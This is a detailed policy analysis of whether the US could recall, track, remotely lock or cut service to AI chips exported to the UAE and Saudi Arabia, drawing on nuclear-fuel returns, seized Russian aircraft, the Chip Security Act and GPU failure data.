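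On November 19, 2025, the US government approved chip exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies may buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips. That could mean the two companies share the total, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) gives the figure as 35,000 each.

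Nvidia designed the GB300 for a rack of 72 accelerators, so 35,000 chips fill 487 racks. HPE, which sells its own version of this rack, lists the weight as 3,300 pounds with coolant, or 1.5 tonnes. The whole consignment would therefore weigh about 730 tonnes. (TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives 1.36 tonnes for the previous model, which would bring the total down to about 660.)

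A 777 Freighter can carry 107 tonnes on 27 main-deck pallets, according to Boeing's *777-8 Freighter*. Moving the racks would take eight flights if crates add a tenth to the weight, or ten if only two crated racks fit on a pallet. Fully loaded, the aircraft can fly about 9,260 kilometres, so it would have to refuel between Abu Dhabi and the United States.

The supplier could also leave the racks behind and take only the compute trays, the flat drawers that hold the accelerators. Each GB300 tray carries four accelerators and weighs 29 kilograms, according to Lenovo, which sells spare trays in their own packaging. The table compares the two methods and also covers a one-gigawatt data centre, which the Middle East Institute estimates would hold roughly 500,000 chips.

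| What goes back | Units | Weight before packing | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 chips, compute trays only | 8,750 trays | 250 tonnes | 3 or 4 |
| 35,000 chips, whole racks | 487 racks | 730 tonnes | 8 to 10 |
| 500,000 chips, whole racks | 6,945 racks | 10,400 tonnes | 110 to 130 |

Even the gigawatt site is within reach of the air-cargo industry, given a few months.

### Taking a rack out of service

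The operator would first stop the computing jobs and deal with the data. Each tray has at least four data drives and a boot drive, or nearly 44,000 drives in all. HPE fits self-encrypting data drives, so an owner can make their contents unreadable by deleting the encryption keys.

Electricians then isolate the power and disconnect the heavy cables that feed the rack's eight power shelves. Technicians close the valves to the cooling loop and drain the liquid. HPE sells a hand pump for this. Lenovo ships its racks filled with pressurised nitrogen instead of water, which lets them tolerate temperatures down to −40°C. With water inside, the limit is 5°C, so a badly drained rack could be damaged in a cold warehouse or aircraft hold.

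The network cables take longer. NVIDIA's (2025) user guide for the earlier GB200 rack lists seven separate networks, including those for storage, management and traffic between racks. In the GB300, each accelerator has its own fast port for traffic between racks, so a crew would have to unplug about 35,000 of these links alone. The cabling inside the rack is best left in place. NVIDIA's published GB200 design uses more than 5,000 copper cables there, and the company added over 100 pounds of steel to the frame because the connectors press together with 6,000 pounds of force.

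If crews could drain, disconnect and crate ten racks a day, the job would take seven weeks. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, leaving 35,000 chips idle would mean about $2.5 million a day in lost rental income.

Much of what makes the chips valuable would stay in the partner's country. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, a newsletter on the finances of data-centre companies, argue that operators rarely move an installed rack because a hall with power, cooling and network connections is scarcer than the chips. The GB300 racks in this example draw about 64 megawatts. The partner could fill the hall with someone else's chips, while the supplier would need another hall of that capacity before it could use the returned ones. The supplier would probably also leave behind the supporting racks of switches, storage and management computers. Yang (2025), in *Advancements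 in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, shows ten of these for every eight racks of accelerators.

A supplier that only wanted to deny the partner the chips could send inspectors to watch the chip trays being shredded instead of flying them back. The partner would have to agree to that too.

### Moving a reactor core is much harder

The fuel in the core of a one-gigawatt reactor contains about 90 tonnes of uranium, which is less than the racks weigh. But used fuel is hot and intensely radioactive. The core gives off around 200 megawatts of heat just after shutdown and still roughly one megawatt a year later. Operators therefore keep used fuel under water, usually for several years, before loading it for transport. Ten years after leaving the reactor, an unshielded fuel assembly could still give a person standing next to it a fatal dose within minutes.

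A large transport cask holds some 20 to 30 assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor and weighs more than 100 tonnes, most of it shielding. One core would need five to ten casks, which would travel by rail and special ship, and someone would have to accept them on arrival. The United States has no permanent repository for the more than 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel from its own power reactors, and few states would welcome spent fuel from a foreign reactor.

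Unused fuel is only slightly radioactive and can travel by lorry in much lighter packages than spent fuel. A utility typically keeps one reload in store. If a supplier could take it back, the reactor could run for an average of nine months after a cutoff instead of 27. Recalling unused fuel would therefore make a cutoff much more damaging, provided the partner handed over the fuel it would need most.

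### Why the host's refusal is decisive

A government may not enforce its laws on another country's territory without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The US government can order Nvidia to ask for chips back and fine it if it doesn't, but US marshals cannot seize chips from a data centre in Abu Dhabi without the United Arab Emirates' consent. The host country's police can keep out anyone sent to collect the chips, and its customs officers can hold the chips at the airport.

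Ownership usually favours the partner as well. In an ordinary sale the buyer owns the chips once they are delivered and paid for, and the US government never owned them. An exporter could keep title by leasing the chips, or include a buyback option in the sale contract. If the partner refused to hand them over, the exporter would have to sue in a local court, or go to arbitration and rely on a local court to enforce the award. A host government that supported the refusal could change the law before the case was heard.

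State ownership also complicates recovering the chips. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, companies that a foreign state owns are generally immune from suit, but an exception for commercial activity would probably cover buying chips. An American court might well rule against such a company, and could then seize its commercial property in the United States, but not chips in Riyadh. The chips' location is probably a bigger obstacle than immunity.

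A partner that gave up its chips would expect to be paid for them. gmt8press' *The United States has authorized the export of advanced American semiconductor products* (2025) puts 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion, a rough figure that seems to exclude the other hardware in the racks. Some nuclear agreements settle compensation in advance. The 2008 US-India agreement, for example, provides for fair market value plus the costs of removal. A chip contract could do the same, or could deny a refund to a buyer that broke the conditions. Without such a term, the chips would keep running while the parties argued over the price.

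Lenders might resist a recall too. Cape Fear Advisors found that the credit agreements of three data-centre companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, bar them from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The lenders count on revenue from customer contracts to repay the loans. A recall would end that revenue, so a lender to a foreign data centre could well side with the partner. A lender that wanted to repossess the racks itself would also depend on the local courts.

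### The host could seize American chips

A host country that can refuse to return its own chips can also seize chips that foreign companies own on its territory. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis on the legal site Just Security, describes reported terms under which the UAE could import 500,000 chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest, about 400,000, to American companies operating in the UAE, where the police could reach them. The analysis raises the possibility that Gulf states might "try to seize control of the chips" if they thought Washington had broken its side of the deal, or if AI became so important that they wanted more control over it.

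The American owners would then face the same obstacles as a supplier attempting a recall, although they would hold undisputed title. Their position would be even weaker if they only rented space in buildings G42 owned.

If a Gulf state seized the chips, Washington could freeze its sovereign funds' very large investments in the United States, and American companies would probably not install chips there again. The state would also need the passwords and encryption keys, or engineers able to rebuild the system without them. These risks and obstacles make seizure unlikely in an ordinary dispute. But a supplier that tried to recall chips from a partner would have to consider what the partner could take in return, which in the UAE could soon be several times what G42 owns.

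### Fuel that owners agreed to return

The largest nuclear returns have involved research reactors, many of which ran on highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235). The United States and the Soviet Union had exported this fuel for decades and later worried that thieves or governments might use it in bombs. In 1996 the US Department of Energy began taking back American-origin fuel, and it has received well over a tonne of highly enriched uranium. Since 2002, a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA has returned more than two tonnes of Russian-origin material to Russia from over a dozen countries.

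The owners benefited from returning the fuel. For American-origin fuel, the United States paid for shipping and disposal from poorer countries, while richer countries paid a fee but no longer had to store the waste. Many reactors also got help switching to low-enriched fuel. Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012, bringing the total removed over two years to more than 200 kilograms, and the United States paid for a new neutron research facility in Kharkiv.

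Even under these friendly conditions, a host could stop a shipment at the last minute. In November 2009, Libya had 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium packed in seven casks, ready for a Russian aircraft to collect. Muammar Gaddafi's government, unhappy with how the United States was treating it, refused to let the shipment leave. The casks sat under light guard for about a month before Libya relented. In 2011, Belarus suspended its promised return after Washington imposed new sanctions.

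These programmes are weak evidence that a chip recall would work, because spent research fuel is mostly a burden to its owner, while a working accelerator earns money. Old chips may be more like spent fuel. HPE already offers trade-in and return programmes for ageing equipment in many countries. A supplier could build on this by licensing a partner's next generation of chips only as the partner returned the previous one. The partner would give up machines it was about to replace, and the supplier would at least limit how many chips could be misused.

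### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were leasing more than 500 aircraft from foreign companies, which owned the planes outright. Russia had also joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty that gives aircraft lessors and lenders an international register of their claims and quick ways to repossess aircraft. No such treaty covers computer servers.

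European sanctions required aircraft lessors to end their Russian leases by March 28, 2022. In early March, Russia banned the planes from leaving, and it then passed a law that let airlines put them on the Russian register. AerCap, the largest lessor, had 135 aircraft and 14 engines with Russian airlines and recovered 22 aircraft and three engines. Russia's transport minister said 78 planes had been seized abroad. Lessors recovered planes mainly at airports outside Russia where the government cooperated. An installed rack of chips stays in the country, so a supplier could not recover it this way.

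Most of the money the lessors received came from insurance. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that insurers had to cover the losses under war-risk policies, and awarded AerCap about $1 billion. Вечер's *НАЈГОЛЕМ СПОР ВО ИСТОРИЈАТА НА АВИЈАЦИЈАТА* (2026) puts the seized aircraft at more than 400 and the compensation at over $8 billion. Litigation has continued among the insurers. Chubb had paid AerCap $57.6 million and Fidelis $240 million, according to Corry's *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* (2026). In May 2026 the court rejected their claims to recover around $340 million and directed them to subrogation, in which an insurer that has paid a claim takes over its customer's rights against others. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* covers another dispute, in which reinsurers contend that Russian law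 prevents lessors from claiming directly under the airlines' own policies.

Russia did pay for some of the planes. In September 2023 AerCap received about $645 million in an insurance settlement for 17 aircraft and five spare engines that it had leased to Aeroflot and a subsidiary. Other lessors made similar settlements, many of them backed by Russian state money. The lessors' claims were worth paying to remove because the planes needed to travel. Once a lessor had settled, an airline could fly the plane to friendly countries with less fear of seizure on landing.

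Russian airlines carried about 112 million passengers in 2024, compared with 128 million in 2019, although Boeing and Airbus had stopped supplying parts and technical support in March 2022. Many observers had expected the airlines' fleet to shrink quickly. The airlines bought parts through intermediaries in countries such as Turkey, the UAE and China, and Reuters found at least $1.2 billion of such imports in customs records from May 2022 to June 2023. They also stripped some planes to repair others, and Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for maintenance. Russian regulators approved more local repair work.

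Russian airlines did have trouble with their newest jets. S7, one of the largest, had to ground many of its Airbus A320neos because it could not get their American engines overhauled. Even so, the government expects to keep the rest flying for years. Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) describes a draft resolution that would let airlines keep operating foreign-leased aircraft and engines until the end of 2028, almost seven years after the lessors asked for them back.

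Russia had less to lose by refusing to return leased aircraft than most chip buyers would have by refusing to return chips. It was already at war and under heavy sanctions, and it could not expect new Boeings even if it returned the old ones. A Gulf state that wanted next year's accelerators would be more reluctant to refuse. Still, the lessors recovered only a small part of their fleet, even though they had ownership, a treaty and allied governments on their side.

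### Would an unenforceable recall right still be useful?

A supplier might want a recall clause even if it never expected to recover any chips. Under the clause, a partner that kept the chips after a recall would be in breach from a definite date. Lenders, insurers and foreign customers might then avoid the data centre, and a court could award damages against the partner's assets abroad. The supplier could also offer to drop the demand in return for inspections or the removal of some of the chips. A clause would have made Washington's 1977 request for Taiwan's plutonium easier to justify to other governments, and it would do the same for a chip recall.

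If a partner ignored a demand to return its chips, other partners would see that they could keep theirs, and the supplier would have to choose between escalating and looking weak. This gives the supplier a reason not to make the demand at all. Of the four responses to a breach, a successful recall would probably hurt most, since the partner would lose its computing power as soon as crews unplugged the racks, but the threat of a recall is also the easiest for a partner to disbelieve.

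A deposit would make the right to recall chips more believable. Suppose a buyer of $1 billion worth of chips had to leave $200 million in a New York bank, and the contract let the supplier keep the money if the buyer didn't return the chips on request. The supplier could then impose a loss without needing physical access to the chips. A buyer that valued the chips at more than the deposit would keep them anyway, so the deposit would have to exceed what a breach was worth to the buyer, which could be far more than the price of the hardware.

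## Could chips be switched off from a distance instead?

Switching a chip off remotely would not require aircraft or help from the partner's police, so it would avoid most of the obstacles to a recall. But no exported accelerator is known to have a mechanism that lets the supplier disable it remotely, and Nvidia says its chips have none. Software can already report where a chip is, and in some data centres abroad an American company can close a customer's account.

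### Checking where a chip is

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server near the approved data centre sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key its manufacturer stored in it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip. If the exchange takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second.

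Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because light could not travel farther and back in that time. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and network equipment slows them further. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

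The server has to be close to the chip for the test to be useful near a border. Abu Dhabi is about 240 kilometres from the Iranian coast, so a reply would have to arrive within 1.6 milliseconds to rule out Iran. A server in the same city could meet that limit, but it would be on the partner's territory, and the supplier would have to be sure nobody had tampered with it.

If a chip doesn't respond to a location check, it might be in a smuggler's warehouse, but it might also be broken, switched off, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Location checks also don't reveal who is using a chip, so every chip in the remote-access cases that Senator Scott described would have passed. A chip that fails the check keeps running, so the supplier still needs another way to respond.

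### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks like these compulsory. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026 allows a year from enactment and a wider choice of methods. Under the provisions quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" with techniques feasible when the Act becomes law.

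The mechanism can be software, firmware (the low-level software that runs a device), hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, lists on-site audits, company statements and timed signals among the options. The department would choose among them, so it could satisfy the Act without any electronic tracking.

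Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits. The criticism is fair, although the wording would still allow the department to order surprise audits.

The main duty is to detect diverted chips, and it does not require a way to stop them. Read literally, it applies only when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it would not cover chips that a partner has already installed and keeps where they are. Even if the bill passed quickly, many of the chips now in use would go unchecked.

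In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said to him in technical discussions, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about this. The company's decision in November to require tracking software from some customers makes Foster's account easier to believe.

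Supporters say the tools to verify a chip's location already exist. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites working prototypes on Nvidia chips that use the chips' existing security features. If so, manufacturers would not have to redesign the chips. The page also argues that tracking would allow more exports, because officials who could trace chips would have less reason to refuse sales to whole regions. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made a similar case to congressional leaders in June 2026, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, relaying an NBC report. All three develop location technology and acknowledged that they would profit from the bill.

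The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with AI OVERWATCH and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection. Faisal reported on December 4, after Scott's approval, that congressional leaders could release the text within days.

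### Nvidia's position on kill switches

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features. Five days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, stated publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

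Reber argued that deliberately building a weakness into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with phones that owners can locate or wipe after a theft, because owners choose to use those features. He did not object to monitoring software that customers knowingly install.

Nvidia announced software of that type in December 2025. Customers could choose whether to install it, and it could read data from their machines but not change how they worked. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free and open-source. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists its uses as mapping a customer's chips around the world, monitoring their health, and checking cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes,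 2026), the software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that buy its chips and rent out computing time, to use software called Fleet Intelligence. The software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia will also keep sending people to check sites after delivery. The company was under heavy political pressure at the time. The day after the announcement, House investigators questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

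Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers a report that cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. This doesn't contradict Reber's statement, since the software still only monitors, but a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer decline it. Partners accept the tracking because they want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the software if promising to do so helped get its customers approved for chips.

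Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 chips in data centres. For comparison, the Action Fund's page cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024.

### Licences that expire

A renewable licence would go further than tracking: the chip would slow down or stop unless the supplier kept giving it permission to run. The manufacturer would build in a counter that holds an allowance of computation, and would store a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. The allowance falls as the chip works. Before it runs out, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs that number and a new allowance together with a private key that only it holds. The chip checks the signature against its public key and refills the counter. Because each request has a new random number, an old licence can't be used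 twice.

This design has an advantage over a switch that waits for an "off" command, which a partner could block by disconnecting its data centre from the internet. With a renewable licence, disconnecting only stops the next licence from arriving. A data centre that stays offline for good reasons could have its licences carried in as files.

A chip with such a licence would be rather like a reactor that needs refuelling. If a normal allowance lasted 30 days, a partner would have 15 days left on average when the supplier stopped renewing, compared with nine months for a reactor with no spare fuel. The partner could stretch the last allowance by running the chips less, as a reactor operator can stretch fuel by reducing power. But it could not stockpile licences unless the supplier issued them in advance, and France could not sell it replacements. The supplier would still have to discover the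 breach first, which could take much longer than 15 days.

Software companies already sell something similar. Nvidia's software for sharing a chip among several virtual machines has to obtain a licence from a server, and performance falls if it can't. This is meant to stop ordinary business customers from using the software without paying, whereas a lock on exported accelerators would have to withstand a government that held the chips and could spend years studying them.

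No working hardware version is publicly known. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms for controlling AI hardware. It classes on-chip metering, which a licence of this sort would need, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype.

Petrie's design, one of those in the review, would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each would contain fewer than 40,000 transistors and would separately check the licence and control some essential part of the chip's logic. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100, but they would be physically exposed all over the chip. A second design puts the control in a single processor inside a protective enclosure. This is easier to defend, but all the security then depends on that processor,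 and nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari considers this the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers designed the counters for debugging rather than security.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such a system, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If they began in December 2026, it would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Manufacturers would have to install the lock before export, so the 35,000 Blackwell chips approved for G42 would never have one.

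Ansari also argues that these mechanisms should aim to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than make it impossible. This seems realistic, but if inspectors found that a partner had broken the lock, the chips would probably still be running, and the supplier would again have to rely on another threat, such as ending future sales.

### The dispute over a built-in lock

Supporters favor a lock mainly because it is fast and reversible. A supplier could stop the chips within weeks of finding a breach, then restart them once the partner had dealt with it. It could also slow them to half speed first. The supplier might be more willing to take a reversible step than to end a trade worth billions of dollars, so the partner would have more reason to believe the threat.

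Switching the chips back on would not undo every effect of a shutdown. A company training a model saves its progress regularly and could resume with little loss, but a hospital or bank that relied on the same chips could not recover the lost days. The supplier's other customers would also know that it was willing to use the lock, even if it later restored service.

Critics worry most about security. Reber cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypted telephones. The government would have held keys that let it listen in. A researcher found a serious flaw the following year, and the project collapsed. The parallel is partial because a licence doesn't need to give anyone access to the data on a chip. But a licensing system would have its own weak points. Someone who stole the private key could issue licences to chips that the supplier wanted to stop. An attack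 on the licensing authority, or a long technical failure, could stop chips whose users had done nothing wrong. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without an attack. Long licence periods would reduce the danger from an outage but would also give a partner in breach more time to finish what it was doing.

The second objection is that buyers will go elsewhere. In August 2025, soon after China's regulator summoned Nvidia, the Chinese government began to discourage companies from buying the H20, even though the chip had no lock and Congress had passed no tracking law. This is some evidence that suspicion alone can reduce sales, but it is not very strong, because Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and had good reason to publicise the danger. A Gulf state with no chip industry to protect might react differently,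 particularly if the lock came with larger deliveries.

The objection about sovereignty is the hardest to answer, because even a perfectly secure lock would not remove it. A government that runs its public services on imported chips would give a foreign government a veto over those services. It would have to trust whoever held office in Washington for the life of the chips, not just the officials who signed the deal. As a compromise, an independent body could issue the licence if it found that the partner had kept its promises. That would protect the partner from a purely political shutdown. It would also make the lock slower to use and take the final decision away from the supplier, so the US government might well refuse.

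These objections are much weaker against location checks. Monitoring software that can't change a chip's settings can't shut down a hospital, although it does give a foreign company some information about where a country keeps its computers. In the American debate, "chip security" often covers both tracking and remote locks, but a partner country could reasonably accept tracking while refusing a lock.

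### Leaving an American company in charge

If an American cloud company runs the data centre, it can cut off a customer without locking the chips. The customer logs in to an account and requests computing time, and the company's software assigns it machines. To end the service, the company cancels the customer's credentials, stops its jobs and blocks its access to stored data. This can take minutes, and the company can reverse it almost as quickly. Before the equipment is exported, a contract must ensure that the company keeps control of it abroad.

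Operators can also see much of what their customers do. Ansari rates operators' billing and equipment records as usable for monitoring today because they show which chips a customer used and for how long. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work. An operator could therefore spot some breaches that location checks would miss, such as a barred company using the chips remotely.

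Cloud companies do cut off foreign customers, as Microsoft did in 2025. In July it suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. In September Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after its own review supported parts of an investigation published by the Guardian into mass surveillance of Palestinians. The newspaper reported that the unit had already moved its data elsewhere. Microsoft had no difficulty ending the service in either case, though neither involved a large cluster of accelerators.

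The United States now relies on data centre operators, including foreign ones, to control who can use chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), overseas data centres need an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the bureau's usual units, in which an H100 scores about 15,800, the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until February 17, 2027 to comply. Nvidia has asked Congress to give the rule a statutory basis, which suggests that the bureau's existing authority over rented computing may be open to challenge.

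Nvidia has also tightened its own conditions. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that neoclouds must give Nvidia their customer lists before it allocates chips to them. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. This is a commercial form of recall, though it seems to apply to chips not yet installed rather than those already in use.

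A foreign operator that ignores the rule risks penalties and the loss of future chips, but American officials can't close its customers' accounts themselves. They can give orders to an American operator, whose managers and assets are within reach of American courts. Under the reported terms for the United Arab Emirates, this would apply to all the chips except the fifth allocated to G42.

Even an American operator can use this power only while the host government allows it. The operator's staff need visas, and its machines need local electricity, cooling and network connections. The host could order the company to keep serving a customer that Washington wanted to cut off, and threaten to fine it or arrest its local managers if it refused. It could also block the connection through which engineers in the United States manage the site or, in the extreme case, seize the data centre.

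The host government has less to gain from interfering if the cutoff affects only one private company. It would have a strong motive to interfere if Washington closed the accounts of the host's own ministries. Operator control is therefore more dependable against individual customers than in a dispute with the state itself.

Some governments deal with the problem before any dispute by requiring a local operator. In France, for example, Orange and Capgemini set up a company called Bleu to run Microsoft's cloud software for public bodies and other sensitive customers. Bleu runs the service, so Microsoft can't simply close those customers' accounts, but Bleu still relies on Microsoft for software updates.

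## Would ending repairs, spare parts and software stop the chips already installed?

If a supplier ended repairs, spare parts and software updates, the installed chips would probably keep working for years. Accelerators rarely fail permanently, many companies make the cables, pumps and power supplies around them, and most of the software already on the machines does not expire. A supplier can withdraw service without entering the partner's country or having built a lock into the chips. The threat to do so is strongest in the first months after a partner installs a new type of machine, before engineers have found its faults.

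### What a running cluster needs

The partner's own staff can do much of the routine work, such as restarting servers and swapping cables, but they depend on suppliers for the rest. The table gives rough estimates for a cluster that has run well for a year and whose owner keeps a normal stock of spares.

| What the supplier provides | Effect of losing it | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement accelerators and boards | Slows the cluster as chips fail | Over years |
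| Network cables and switches | Slows it, and can interrupt large jobs | Months, once spares run out |
| Cooling and power parts | Can stop a rack or a whole hall | At the first failure without a spare |
| Drivers and firmware | Blocks some new models and features | Months to years |
| Paid software licences | Slows or stops the programs that check for them | When the licence expires |
| Security fixes | Stops nothing, but makes break-ins easier | From the next serious flaw |
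| Field engineers | Lengthens repairs and delays new installations | Days, if the fault is unfamiliar |

A failed cooling or power part can stop chips fastest, because a liquid-cooled rack has to shut down within minutes of losing its coolant. These parts are also among the easiest to buy elsewhere, because companies in Europe, Taiwan and China make pumps, hoses and power supplies. Some parts, however, fit only one design of rack.

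Network parts fail steadily but slowly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their switches fail each month. A cluster with 35,000 such links would lose about 20 a month, and its owner could keep enough spares for several years in a storeroom.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that repairs typically take hours or days even with the supplier's help. RDP, a hardware vendor in India, warns that a tray held up at customs can turn a four-hour repair into a two-week outage. RDP has an interest in selling local support, but the delay would be at least as long for a partner that had to smuggle its spare parts.

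### Interrupted jobs and dead chips

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 language models is the best-known evidence that accelerators break often. Over 54 days, a training job on 16,384 H100s had 419 unplanned interruptions, nearly eight a day. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty accelerators and 72 to the accelerators' memory.

Those are counts of stopped jobs. In most large training runs, all the chips work in step and exchange results every few seconds, so a fault in one halts thousands of healthy ones. The operator replaces the faulty server with a spare and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. A reset often clears the fault, and the same chip can fail several times. If all 220 accelerator and memory faults had each destroyed a different chip, the loss would have been about 9 per cent a year, but the real figure was probably much lower.

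Later data from Meta also show that many interruptions have nothing to do with worn-out accelerators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 interruptions to a job on about 32,000 accelerators. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them, but that category includes drives, cables and switches. Accelerator memory accounted for 155 interruptions, faulty accelerator computation for 50 and cooling for only two. A firmware bug stopped some storage drives from saving data.

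A few bad machines can cause a large share of the interruptions. Meta's engineers traced 37 cases of corrupted calculations to seven servers. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean cluster of 63 servers in which three accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job. An operator with no access to replacements could unplug the worst few servers and lose little computing power.

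A serving job, which uses a trained model to answer users' requests, usually runs on far fewer chips than a training job and restarts faster. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) counted 5,762 restarts, an average of 46 a day, with a median recovery time of three and a half minutes. Most failures left the chips usable.

Spare servers matter more for the largest training jobs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 accelerators would fail every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover, so it would make progress only 44 per cent of the time. They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the chips into groups and letting the healthy groups continue while one recovered. A partner short of spares could use the same method but would lose some speed.

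### How often do chips need replacing?

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) gives replacement counts for Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois. Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because they would no longer start, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. The annual replacement rates were therefore 0.36 per cent for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the H100s.

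Six replacements are too few to give precise failure rates. If chips fail at random and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent a year for the A100s and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for the H100s. Six are also too few to show that H100s are less durable. Even if both types failed at the same rate, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that at least two of the six failures would be H100s.

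The rates for a partner's commercial cluster could well be higher. On average, Delta's A100s were busy only 51 per cent of the time and its H100s 41 per cent, whereas Lablup measured over 99 per cent during stable training. The H100 records cover less than five months, which is too short to show ageing. The counts also leave out an initial testing period, when Delta's staff replaced some faulty hardware.

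Still, the contrast between errors and replacements is striking. The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors for those four replacements.

Accelerators contain some of their own spare parts, which a supplier can't withdraw. An A100 or H100 can replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spare rows when it next resets. H100s on the Delta supercomputer averaged about one uncorrectable memory error per chip every ten years, 3.2 times the rate for A100s. A chip with such an error is likely to need replacing only if the spare rows run out or the repair fails for some other reason.

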